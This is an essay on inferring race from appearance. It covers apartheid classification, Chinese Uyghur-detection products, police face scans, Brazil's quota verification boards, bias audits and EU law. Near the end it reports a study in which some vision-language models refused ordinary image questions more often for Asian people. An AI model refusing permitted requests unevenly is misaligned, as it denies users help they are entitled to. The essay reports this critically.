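In the early 1970s the government computerised the register of White, Coloured and Asian people and began to replace their identity cards with a booklet called the "Book of Life". The booklet was meant to combine a person's identity number, marriage record, driving and firearm licences, and address. Until 1986 the identity number included a code for the holder's racial group, so any clerk who knew the code could read a person's race from the number.

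Africans continued to carry reference books, and a separate bureau kept their records and fingerprints. The historian Keith Breckenridge's *Biometric State* (2014) describes how that bureau fell far behind with its filing. As a result, the state's central records were often out of date.

*Automating Apartheid*, a 1982 report by the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, described how the government used IBM computers for the register of White, Coloured and Asian people. Whether IBM was legally responsible for any of the abuses is a separate question. Victims of apartheid took it to US courts in the early 2000s, suing dozens of companies under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue there over violations of international law. By 2015 only Ford and IBM remained as defendants.

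In *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2015), Judge José Cabranes and two colleagues on a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs. The case never went to trial, so the court did not decide what IBM had done. It asked only whether the accusations would be sufficient if they were true. The plaintiffs made three against IBM:

- IBM staff had trained South African officials to produce identity documents. The court rejected this claim because the staff worked for IBM's South African subsidiary, and the statute does not cover conduct that took place entirely abroad.
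- IBM had bid for the contract to produce passbooks. By the plaintiffs' own account, another company, ICL, had won it, and the court held that losing a bid does not violate international law.
- IBM had developed a machine and a program in the United States to make identity documents for Bophuthatswana. This was one of the "homelands" to which the government assigned Black South Africans before taking away their South African citizenship.

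The third accusation came closest to succeeding. The court accepted that the work had a strong enough link to the United States, but the plaintiffs also had to show that IBM intended to further the abuses. The court found that they had plausibly alleged only that IBM knew its work might help the government carry out apartheid.

The court said that IBM's system collected "innocuous population data", which is hard to reconcile with another passage in the ruling that describes such identity documents as "an essential component of the system of racial separation". Records of people's names, birthplaces and ethnic groups may be innocuous in one country but used to strip people of their citizenship in another.

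The appeals court refused to rehear the case in September 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co., et al.* The plaintiffs' lawyers, who included Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, then asked the Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that the appeals court had ignored the majority opinion in an earlier Supreme Court case. The Supreme Court declined in 2016, so IBM won without any court finding that its machines had played no part in apartheid.

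### Most victims had an undisputed classification

The people who had to carry the Bophuthatswana documents were already officially Black, and hardly anyone disputed that, so the documents did not decide anyone's race. Most people whom apartheid harmed were also officially Black, and hardly anyone disputed their classification either.

The 1951 census counted about 12.7 million people in South Africa, so the minister's 90,000 borderline cases were roughly 0.7% of the population. Settling every one of them perfectly would not have changed how the pass laws, the separate schools and the ban on skilled building work applied to the Black majority.

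The forced removals show the same thing on a larger scale. The Surplus People Project, a group of South African researchers, estimated that the state moved about 3.5 million people between 1960 and 1983. Most of them were Black, and few could have stayed by disputing their racial classification. In 1966 the government declared District Six, a largely Coloured neighbourhood in central Cape Town, a White area, and it later removed about 60,000 people. They lost their homes because officials had classified them as Coloured and the law reserved the land for White people, so nearly all of them would still have been removed if the classification had been more careful.

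Greater accuracy would have hurt some people. The families who used Watson's buffer schools to pass as White depended on other people's mistakes and silence. A system that detected all of them would have made fewer errors by the government's standard and removed more children from their schools.

The contradictions in the South African record ruined lives and show that the categories had no firm basis, but they are a poor measure of how much harm the system did. Similarly, a race classifier's error rate measures how often it mislabels people, but the harm also depends on what happens to the people it labels correctly.

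### What Chinese police asked for

The clearest modern example is in China, where police have sought software that judges from a face whether someone is Uyghur. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim Turkic people from Xinjiang, in north-west China. Activists and UN experts say China has held at least a million Muslims in camps there, according to Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. China denies any abuse and says the camps offer vocational training. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of severe repression that amounts to crimes against humanity.

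Companies often sell Uyghur detection as an extra feature of face recognition, but it is race classification and has to be developed separately. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, estimates that a developer would need thousands of Uyghur faces, collected and labelled by hand. Healy wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, and works for IPVM, a US organisation that investigates the surveillance industry. IPVM found most of the public evidence on these detectors, so news stories from different outlets often rest on the same documents, many of which came from the companies' own websites.

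The demand for ethnicity recognition came from the police. In 2017 a draft standard of China's Ministry of Public Security listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions of a surveillance system. IPVM reports that the draft required only 70% accuracy. The ministry never published it, but another standard published that year included "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. Such features are officially only recommended, but a supplier of the standards told IPVM that companies should treat them as mandatory.

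Government buyers were more explicit. IPVM found 12 projects from 2018 and 2019, from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the coast, that required software to pick out Uyghurs. Most of the buyers were police departments, and one was a court in Guangxi. All 12 projects were outside Xinjiang, so the buyers wanted to notice Uyghurs in places where few of them live. With so few Uyghurs there, most alarms from a detector that met only the 70% requirement would be false.

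### What the companies tested and sold

On 8 January 2018 Huawei and Megvii, a face recognition company, completed a report on whether Megvii's software would run on Huawei's equipment. The software's "basic functions" included a "Uyghur alert", which passed the test. IPVM found the report, marked confidential, on Huawei's public website (IPVM, *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, 2020). Huawei deleted it after IPVM asked about it.

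Huawei replied that the report was "simply a test" and that nobody had used the function in practice. The report is consistent with this, since it mentions no customer or location. Huawei later said it does not develop systems that identify people by ethnic group. This is harder to accept, because Healy found a patent application that Huawei had filed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2018 for a system that labels passers-by as Uyghur or Han, China's majority. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups, but would not discuss the report on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's article slander.

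Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, went beyond testing and advertised a camera as able to distinguish Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy. The advertisement was on its Chinese website for about seven months in 2019, IPVM found. Hikvision deleted the page when IPVM asked about it. In 2020 it told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that it had removed its "recognition function" through a software update and that the function had not focused on a single ethnic group. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* points out that the advertisement had named Uyghurs.

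Later documents cast more doubt on Hikvision's statement. In December 2022, a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection in its standard configuration, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). In October 2023, Rollet and Kashga reported in *China* that a current Hikvision guide for programmers still had a field for whether a person was "an ethnic minority". Hikvision also deleted that field.

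The second-largest camera maker, Dahua, offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings". Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that a warning for "non-local Uyghurs" passed an internal test in March 2019. A face cannot show whether someone is local, so this warning presumably combined a guess about ethnicity with other records. Dahua says on its US website that it has never developed products aimed at a specific ethnic group, according to The Standard's *Chinese surveillance firm selling cameras with 'skin color analytics'*.

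The products' categories reveal much about their purpose. China recognises 56 ethnic groups, but software from a third camera maker, Uniview, had a code for only one, the Uyghurs, according to IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation*. Healy found that Tiandy, another manufacturer, offered "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs" as races. A programming guide from the cloud company Kingsoft shows a sample face with a 48.7% confidence score for being Uyghur.

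### What is in use in 2025 and 2026?

A police request, a passed test or a signed contract is weaker evidence of use than a system that someone saw running. The strongest report of actual use is an April 2019 *New York Times* article, which described police in the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia checking 500,000 times in one month whether a face was Uyghur. Asher-Schapiro's 2021 article quotes experts who did not know to what extent ethnic recognition was working across China. One of them, Greg Walton, who had studied police databases, said their fields for race and skin colour were not always filled in. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and concluded that coordination between the many surveillance systems was partial at best.

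The most recent evidence comes from 346,298 procurement records that the research group C4ADS collected from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, the newest from January 2026. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports that one of the group's search terms was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This suggests that buyers wanted such an alarm, but it does not show whether the alarm relies on faces or identity cards, or whether anyone still runs it.

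*The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne 2026) reports that C4ADS counted 368 digital surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, with police listed as the buyer in 55 of them. C4ADS counted a contract only if it contained at least two of 165 terms. These figures cover surveillance of every kind, so they don't show how common Uyghur detection is. They are also probably too low, since the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts.

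It is well established that Chinese police sought software to identify Uyghurs from their faces, that companies built it, and that at least one local government bought a product that included it as late as December 2022. Police very probably still use some of this software, because demand remains, but direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 is lacking.

There is better evidence that the Chinese state discriminates using ethnicity it already has on record. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group. According to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025), officials in Xinjiang classified people as high, medium or low risk, often with scores out of 100, and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to Xinjiang's central data platform, which combines information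 from many sources and flags people for investigation. This platform is the closest modern equivalent of the South African register, and it does not need to infer anyone's ethnicity from a face.

The experience of Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, shows how much the record matters. In 2019 she was living in Xinjiang and could pass as Han. When she left her own police precinct, she pretended to have forgotten her identity card and acted like a wealthy Han student. One day she forgot to pretend, put her card on a scanner at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020). Her record set off the alarm, although guards judging her by appearance alone would have let her through.

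A Uyghur detector is useful to the police mainly where they have no identity card to scan, such as on a street far from Xinjiang. Its closest South African counterpart is therefore the policeman who saw an African man in a white suburb and demanded his pass, rather than the board that decided people's race. The policeman used appearance only to choose whom to stop, and his judgment had no legal effect on the man's race. A more accurate detector makes it harder for a Uyghur to avoid the police.

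### Searching video and profiling customers

According to Asher-Schapiro, police in New York, Italy and New Zealand have also wanted to search video by race. In 2018 *The Intercept* reported that IBM had used footage from New York police cameras to develop a program that could search for people by skin tone. The police department said it had tried the program but dropped it in 2016.

A detective who looks for a light-skinned man in a red jacket has a witness's description of one suspect, while with a Uyghur alarm, group membership is itself the reason for suspicion. The same software can do both. In a 2019 patent that Healy describes, the Chinese AI company SenseTime gave the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard." That search could be used to find a particular suspect, or to find every Uyghur man in a city who fits the description.

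China's standards also apply in places with no obvious connection to policing. A November 2020 tender for a small housing project in Beijing required cameras to meet a standard that allows sorting people by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle, according to Asher-Schapiro. Another standard, for police video, lists five skin colours: white, Black, brown, yellow and "others".

Companies have also sold race classification for commercial use. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that businesses used it to find out who looked at their advertisements or bought their products. Alibaba's cloud division offered a function that checked whether a face in an online picture or video was Uyghur, as part of a service for removing unwanted content. In 2019, Dell and a Chinese surveillance company used Dell's official WeChat account to advertise a laptop with "all-race recognition", according to the Associated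 Press investigation.

Outside China, documented cases of a business refusing someone a service because software inferred their race from their face are hard to find. This may be partly because the victims would not know why they were refused. But race classifiers have been cheap and easy to obtain for years, and their known commercial uses are mostly market research. American companies that have excluded people by race online, as with the Facebook housing advertisements, could do so without analysing faces.

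### When officers choose whom to scan

Two recent cases often cited in discussions of racist face technology do not involve a race classifier. In one, the US government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota in early 2026. They used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that agents chose people by racial profiling and scanned citizens and migrants alike. Their article is a work of advocacy, but it clearly describes agents judging people by appearance before using the software.

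South Wales Police use face recognition in a similar way. In 2025, officers chose 257 adults and 14 children to photograph and search for a match. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

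A person from a minority was therefore about four times as likely to be scanned as a white person. The ratio falls to about 2.6 when scans are compared with arrests instead of population. Neither ratio proves that officers were prejudiced, since more than half of the scans were of people suspected of a crime, wanted by the police or in breach of bail. But with 271 scans, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The police accepted that the figures raise concerns and said they were reviewing their approach.

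The software can add errors of its own. Alvi Choudhury was arrested in February 2026 for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after a facial recognition program confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

These cases resemble apartheid policing more than apartheid classification, because in both an officer looks at a person, decides to stop them and then checks a record. They also show that a police force can treat racial groups differently without using software that labels race.

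### Is the harm in the classifier or in the institution?

Luke Stark, a scholar of technology and society, argues in *Facial Recognition Is the Plutonium of AI* (2019) that facial recognition is harmful because of how it works. Any program that analyses faces turns facial features into numbers and uses those numbers to sort people. Racism has long depended on treating visible differences between bodies as signs of deeper ones, so Stark thinks such a program supports racism even when it is accurate and its developers mean well. Stark compares facial recognition to plutonium because both have few legitimate uses and are too dangerous for general use.

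Stark's argument also covers face recognition, but it is most convincing for race classifiers, which output a racial category directly, and especially for the Uyghur detectors. A developer who collects thousands of Uyghur faces to train a program that only sorts faces into "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur" has made a tool with hardly any use except to single out Uyghurs.

The opposing view is that harm depends on the institution that uses a label and the rules it attaches to that label. Companies that sell the technology have an interest in this view. Huawei described its products as "general-purpose", and Hikvision said it does not oversee how customers use its cameras. But the view does not necessarily excuse them, because a company that sells the police an alarm that detects Uyghur faces knows which institution will use it and can guess how.

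The South African record mostly supports the institutional view. The state did enormous harm without an automated race classifier. The ban on mixed marriages was older than the population register, and the Group Areas Act took effect on the same day as the Population Registration Act, so the policy of segregation did not grow out of the classification. Xinjiang's risk scores also support this view, since they used ethnicity that the state already had on record. The scans in South Wales support it too, because officers there did not need a race label.

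Stark is right, though, that once a label exists for one purpose, it is easier to use for another, which the institutional view tends to miss. Once everyone in South Africa had an official race, Parliament could reserve a job or a university for one group without working out who belonged to it. A race classifier could similarly make it easier to sort people by race using cameras installed to watch traffic or prevent theft.

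The table compares the modern cases with three conditions in South Africa: race had official consequences, a shared record carried the label, and people were classified by appearance.

| Case | Official consequences of race or ethnicity | Shared record of the label | Who or what judges appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa under the Act | Yes, in many laws | Yes | Officials and boards |
| Xinjiang's risk scores | Yes, lower scores for Uyghurs | Yes | Nobody needs to |
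| Uyghur alarms elsewhere in China | Yes, an alert to the police | Ethnicity is on identity cards | A race classifier |
| US immigration scans | None officially, but critics report profiling | The app searches for identities | Agents |
| South Wales police scans | None officially, but scans are uneven | The search is for identities | Officers |
| Commercial profiling outside China | Rarely documented | Usually none known | A race classifier |

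Only the Chinese cases combine official discrimination with a state record of everyone's ethnicity, and they include the most harmful uses of race classifiers so far. This is what one would expect if policy predicts how race classifiers are used. The easiest way to foresee a harmful use is therefore to look at how a government treats a minority before looking at its software.

The software still affects how quickly such a government can act. When Healy wrote in 2021, detecting a minority from faces required an expensive collection of labelled pictures, and the work produced patents, tests and product pages. With a vision-language model, a user only has to ask a question about a picture. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well general models recognise Uyghurs, but a police force that found a model good enough could start using it without asking a supplier to build anything. Investigators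 would then have far fewer documents to find.

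## Can classification by appearance serve fair ends, and what do the rules allow?

Race labels can also help people who face discrimination. A government trying to make up for past exclusion needs to know whom it excluded, and a researcher testing an employer for bias needs to know which applicants the employer thought were Black. South Africa and Brazil both use racial categories for redress, but only Brazil has official boards judge people by their appearance.

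### South Africa kept the categories

South Africa's Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to recruit and promote more people from groups that apartheid held back. These groups include "black people", which the Act defines as Africans, Coloureds and Indians. A court added Chinese South Africans in 2008. The Act contains no method for deciding which group someone belongs to, and the state no longer has a racial register or boards to settle doubtful cases.

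Employees now state their own group on a form. If someone refuses or gives inaccurate information, the Act's regulations allow the employer to work out the group from reliable existing or historical records. For older employees, such a record may be based on an apartheid official's decision. The regulations don't require employers to judge by appearance, but an employer who suspects a false declaration may well do so because of how the person looks.

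The best-known dispute concerned Coloured prison staff in the Western Cape. Their department passed them over for promotion because it wanted its staff to match the national population, which is about 9% Coloured. The Western Cape's population is nearly half Coloured. Gon (2015), in *Who is entitled to determine the race of a person*, reports an objection by Jeff Rudin, who had worked on the Act as a parliamentary researcher for the ruling African National Congress. Rudin said that Parliament had grouped Africans, Coloureds and Indians together to avoid ranking their suffering, and that later regulations contradicted the Act by counting them separately.

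In 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the department should also have considered the region's population. But it still allowed employers to treat Coloured people as a separate group and to reject Coloured candidates where that group was already well represented. Nobody in the case doubted that the staff were Coloured, and the argument was about how the department could treat them because of that classification. Most of apartheid's harm likewise came from how people were treated once they had been classified.

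Gon, a policy fellow at the South African Institute of Race Relations, would use disadvantage as the only criterion. Peter Swanepoel agrees in *How post-apartheid South Africa inherited the logic it claims to reject*, an opinion piece on the institute's news site, Daily Friend. He describes a family with a white father, a black mother and children who look white, and asks which box the children should tick. He would measure income, school quality and neighbourhood deprivation instead, as Britain and New Zealand do when they allocate some public money.

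Swanepoel also writes that over a hundred statutes and regulations now use race, which he considers more comprehensive than the Population Registration Act. That comparison is weak, because none of the current laws restricts where people live or whom they marry. His proposal to use a measure of poverty is stronger, because it would help poor people without labelling anyone by race. But it would not help a well-off applicant whom an employer rejects for looking Black, and a government could not detect such rejections without some record of race.

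### Brazil's verification boards

Swanepoel cites Brazil as a warning, because boards there decide whether applicants look Black enough for a quota. A 2014 law reserved 20% of openings in the federal civil service for Black candidates, defined as those who call themselves *preta* (black) or *parda* (brown). In 2017, the Supreme Court allowed boards to check candidates' declarations, provided that candidates could defend themselves. A 2025 law raised the quota to 30% and extended it to Indigenous people and quilombolas, members of communities founded by escaped slaves.

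The University of São Paulo's experience shows why institutions wanted boards. From 2018 to 2022 it accepted every candidate's own declaration of race, and Black student groups reported many cases of fraud. Typically, a candidate whom nobody saw as Black claimed a place on the basis of a Black ancestor. In *Heteroidentificação na Universidade de São Paulo*, Módolo explains that prejudice in Brazil follows people's looks more than their ancestry. If quotas exist to help people affected by that prejudice, then appearance is the right test and ancestry is irrelevant.

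The boards therefore consider skin colour, facial features and hair. CNMP's *Guia Prático para Comissões de Heteroidentificação*, a practical guide for board members, rules out ancestry, clothing, cultural behaviour and religion as criteria, whereas South Africa's 1967 clause required officials to consider "habits, education and speech". The guide's sample questions cover how other people see the candidate and whether the family sees them as Black, which comes close to South Africa's test of general acceptance, but the answers carry less weight than appearance.

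The university's procedure has three stages:

1. Boards of five people look at a photograph and vote. If they do not approve the candidate, or if the picture is blurred or badly lit, the candidate goes on to the second stage. A photograph can therefore admit someone but not exclude them.
2. Another board of five looks at the candidate, in person or by video. The university calls this an interview, but the board does not conduct it as a series of questions and answers.
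3. A rejected candidate can appeal to a separate panel. In 2025 the rules restricted this panel to the recording of the interview, although the university told Módolo that it could also consider photographs and information in the appeal.

Between 2023 and 2025 the boards assessed 5,568 candidates, and the share approved from a photograph alone rose from 61% to 91%. Módolo suggests that board members may have become more skilled, or that fewer people made doubtful declarations. The appeal results are less reassuring. The table shows how often the appeal panel overturned rejections for each of the university's three admission routes.

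| Admission route | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university's own exam | 36% | 28% | 49% |
| The national school-leaving exam | 4% | 47% | 100% |
| The state exam for public schools | Not yet in use | 20% | 40% |

The 4% is two of 49 appeals and the 100% is 11 of 11, so the individual percentages mean little. Still, the two sets of trained assessors often disagreed about the same people. Módolo helped design the procedure and train its first board members, which makes this admission more credible.

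Judges disagreed with the boards too. Módolo traced 79 lawsuits over their decisions. Candidates won two of the ten from 2023, just over half of the 64 from 2024 and none of the five from 2025. In 2024, newspapers widely reported on two candidates, for law and medicine, whom boards had rejected by video. The university's rector promised to hold every stage in person from 2025, but the university then moved all interviews online.

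In the federal civil service, some candidates had less chance to defend themselves. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and public defenders examined the boards for the Unified National Competition, a joint exam for jobs in many federal bodies. Their joint note, Ministério Público Federal and Defensoria Pública da União's *Nota Técnica Conjunta PFDC-MPF/DPU-DNDH Nº 1/2025* (2025), lists several faults:

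- Many rejected candidates received only the words "not eligible", without reasons.
- The organisers withheld the boards' written opinions and the photographs taken at the assessment.
- The appeal form had too little space and did not accept documents.
- Different boards reached conflicting decisions because they had no uniform guidelines.
- The organisers published the assessors' names the night before the assessments, about two weeks late, so candidates could not check for conflicts of interest.

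Candidates also complained that boards had systematically excluded lighter-skinned Black people. The ministry in charge denied this and refused to suspend the results. It said its rules did not require detailed reasons and short answers spared candidates embarrassment. It confirmed that some boards had rejected people whom other boards had accepted, and explained that each assessment was independent.

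The boards' independence makes contradictory decisions likely, but it also limits the damage, because one board's decision is not entered in a register that governs the rest of a person's life. At the University of São Paulo, a rejected candidate can still compete for an ordinary place if their marks are high enough. People also choose to apply for a quota place, whereas nobody could opt out of classification under apartheid.

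The prosecutors and defenders recommended full access to the boards' opinions, recorded sessions and independent audits. They also wanted scoring systems and standard scales for skin tone, hair texture and facial features. Scales might make boards more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how dark a person's skin must be to qualify.

None of these three documents mentions AI that judges race. On the boards they describe, people make the judgments, even at the photograph stage. It is unclear whether any other Brazilian board has tried a race classifier. A university could easily automate the photograph stage by letting a model approve clear cases and sending everyone else to a human board. But FairFace has no *parda* category, and a model trained on past decisions would learn from boards that appeal panels often overruled.

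### Why auditors use perceived race

Researchers who look for discrimination have a reason like Brazil's to classify people by appearance. Someone who discriminates on sight reacts to the race they perceive, whatever the other person would write on a form. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, an audit of this kind, tested whether referees in the Women's National Basketball Association treated players differently by race, and whether this changed after 2007, when newspapers reported on racial bias among referees in the men's league.

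The researchers labelled 505 players and 69 referees as Black or non-Black from photographs, once with FairFace and once with human raters who gave their first impression. They then estimated how a Black player's fouls per 40 minutes changed, relative to a non-Black player's, when the referees went from all Black to all non-Black. A positive number means that non-Black referees called relatively more fouls on Black players.

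| Period | FairFace's labels | Human raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 2007–2010 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| 2011–2014 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

FairFace and the raters agreed on 94.8% of the labels, and the two columns are similar. But only the −0.26 is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.046, compared with 0.205 for FairFace's −0.18). The researchers concluded that referees had overcorrected after the publicity by calling fewer fouls on players of a different race. If they had used only FairFace's labels for this test, they could not have reported a significant result for that period.

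Both methods labelled 335 players as Black, but FairFace labelled 23 referees as Black and the raters labelled 27. Since three referees work each game, relabelling one of them changes the crew's racial make-up by a third. Even a classifier that is accurate enough for most purposes can therefore affect whether an audit finds discrimination. An auditor should run the analysis with more than one set of labels, as these researchers did, and distrust a result that depends on how a few people are labelled.

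### Self-reported race and skin tone

Self-reported race suits other questions, such as whether people who call themselves Latino earn less than others, but an auditor who works from public photographs usually can't ask people for it. Most people's answers are fairly stable. Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked 162 million people's answers to the 2000 and 2010 US censuses and found that about 6% had changed their reported race or Hispanic origin. Changes were rare among non-Hispanic people who had called themselves only White, only Black or only Asian, and much more common among American Indians and people who had given several races. The people who are hardest to classify from a photograph are therefore also more likely to change their own answer.

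Recording skin tone seems to offer a way to avoid racial categories. Annotators often use the Monk scale, which has ten colour patches from light to dark. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had one expert label 3,564 people on this scale and two more annotators relabel 1,000 of them. The instructions forbade annotators to infer anything from race. On average, annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of people and were within one step of each other for 88%. The scale is therefore useful for comparing light and dark skin across a large group, but not for stating one person's exact tone.

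Skin-tone ratings also depend on the race of the person being rated. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), Cook, Howard and colleagues measured eight people's skin with a colour sensor and had 1,523 others rate photographs of them. Half the raters used the Monk scale and half used a ten-step scale the researchers designed. On both scales, raters placed people who identified as Black about two steps darker than people who identified as White at the same measured lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all did this.

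The raters nonetheless agreed closely. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.92, depending on the scale and the camera, where 1 means all raters gave each person the same rating and 0 means the ratings did not distinguish between people. They could agree and still be biased because they shared the bias. With only eight faces, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to matter. An auditor who replaces race labels with skin-tone ratings may unknowingly still be measuring perceived race.

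Software can measure the skin colour in a photograph without a rater, but lighting affects the result. Skin tone also can't replace race when race is what matters. The basketball study measured skin lightness from photographs on a scale of 0 to 100, and the two groups overlapped, with Black players ranging from 21 to 71 and non-Black players from 42 to 79.

### What European law bans and allows

The EU's AI Act has banned some race classification since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

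- Someone sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it.
- It is a biometric categorisation system.
- It categorises individual people.
- It does so from their biometric data, such as their faces.
- It infers a sensitive characteristic, such as race, religion or political opinions.

A shop camera that labelled each customer by race would meet all five conditions of the ban. So would a classifier that approved candidates for a racial quota, because the ban has no exception for good purposes. A board could legally make the same decisions by eye, since the Act covers only AI.

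The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission reads the ban, but they do not bind courts. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the ban would cover a system that claims to deduce race from a voice, but not a feature that is strictly necessary, for technical reasons, to another commercial service.

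The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. This exception protects much of the auditing described above, because researchers need labelled faces to test whether a program fails one group more often than another. It also covers law enforcement datasets, which could give police an argument for sorting stored video by race. The ban lists "race" but not ethnic origin, although EU data protection law lists both. A company selling something like China's Uyghur alarms could try to use that gap, though a court might well read "race" broadly.

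Other biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics, such as sex, is legal but counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and says that a system on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030.

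The start date for the duty to inform people did not change. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system has had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, as the law firms COBALT (in *Digital Omnibus on AI*) and VdA confirm. The law exempts some systems that detect crime.

The new regulation also gives more developers and users of AI a legal basis for processing sensitive data, including race, to detect and correct bias. They must first consider whether artificial or other data would be enough, and must later delete any sensitive data they use. According to Orrick, the change does not require anyone to look for bias.

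### Withdrawn labels and refused questions

Some companies have voluntarily stopped offering certain labels. Google dropped gender labels from its image service in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew gender and age estimates from its face service in 2022, but neither change concerned race. The clearest withdrawals of ethnic labels came from Chinese companies after journalists or IPVM had exposed the labels. Alibaba said in 2020 that it had removed ethnic tags from its products. Hikvision made a similar statement, but later documents cast doubt on it. Companies also can't withdraw programs that people have already downloaded, and packages such as DeepFace still label race for anyone who installs them.

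Six general vision-language models never refused when Atabuzzaman and Thomas asked them to choose one of FairFace's seven race categories. Liao and colleagues did find refusals in 2026, but in reply to broader questions and mostly from Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, which refused most often when the picture showed an Asian person. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time.

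Phi-3.5-Vision mostly declined outright, while Qwen2-VL more often gave a safety disclaimer. About 8% of Qwen2-VL's answers and 7% of Phi-3.5-Vision's were empty. The gap between groups appeared in questions about what was visible as well as those that called for a guess about the person, so the models were not just avoiding speculation. Both are small, older models, so larger current ones may behave differently, and Liao and colleagues used only ten pictures per group. But a refusal that depends on the group is itself unequal treatment, since an Asian user who wants a photograph described for an ordinary reason gets less help.

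### Can a person find out and object?

People whose race is labelled by a model usually can't learn the label or contest it. Apartheid's victims at least knew their classification, and they won most of the reported court appeals that Erasmus counted. Brazilian candidates learn the result and can appeal, although some had to do so without seeing the board's reasons or their own photographs. South African employees state their own group, so an error would normally occur when someone overrides their answer.

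In the EU, people should now receive a notice that a system is categorising them, but the notice need not include the label they were given. Anyone who breaks the ban on inferring race is unlikely to post one. People can request their personal data under data protection law and demand a correction, but they must first know whom to ask, and the company may already have deleted the picture.

People in a research dataset rarely know that their faces are in it. A wrong label does them little direct harm as long as the researchers report only averages, but if a company trains a classifier on the dataset, the error can lead it to mislabel other people. If an employer or landlord privately asks a vision-language model about the race of someone in a photograph, that person has no reason to suspect that they were classified and no official decision to appeal.
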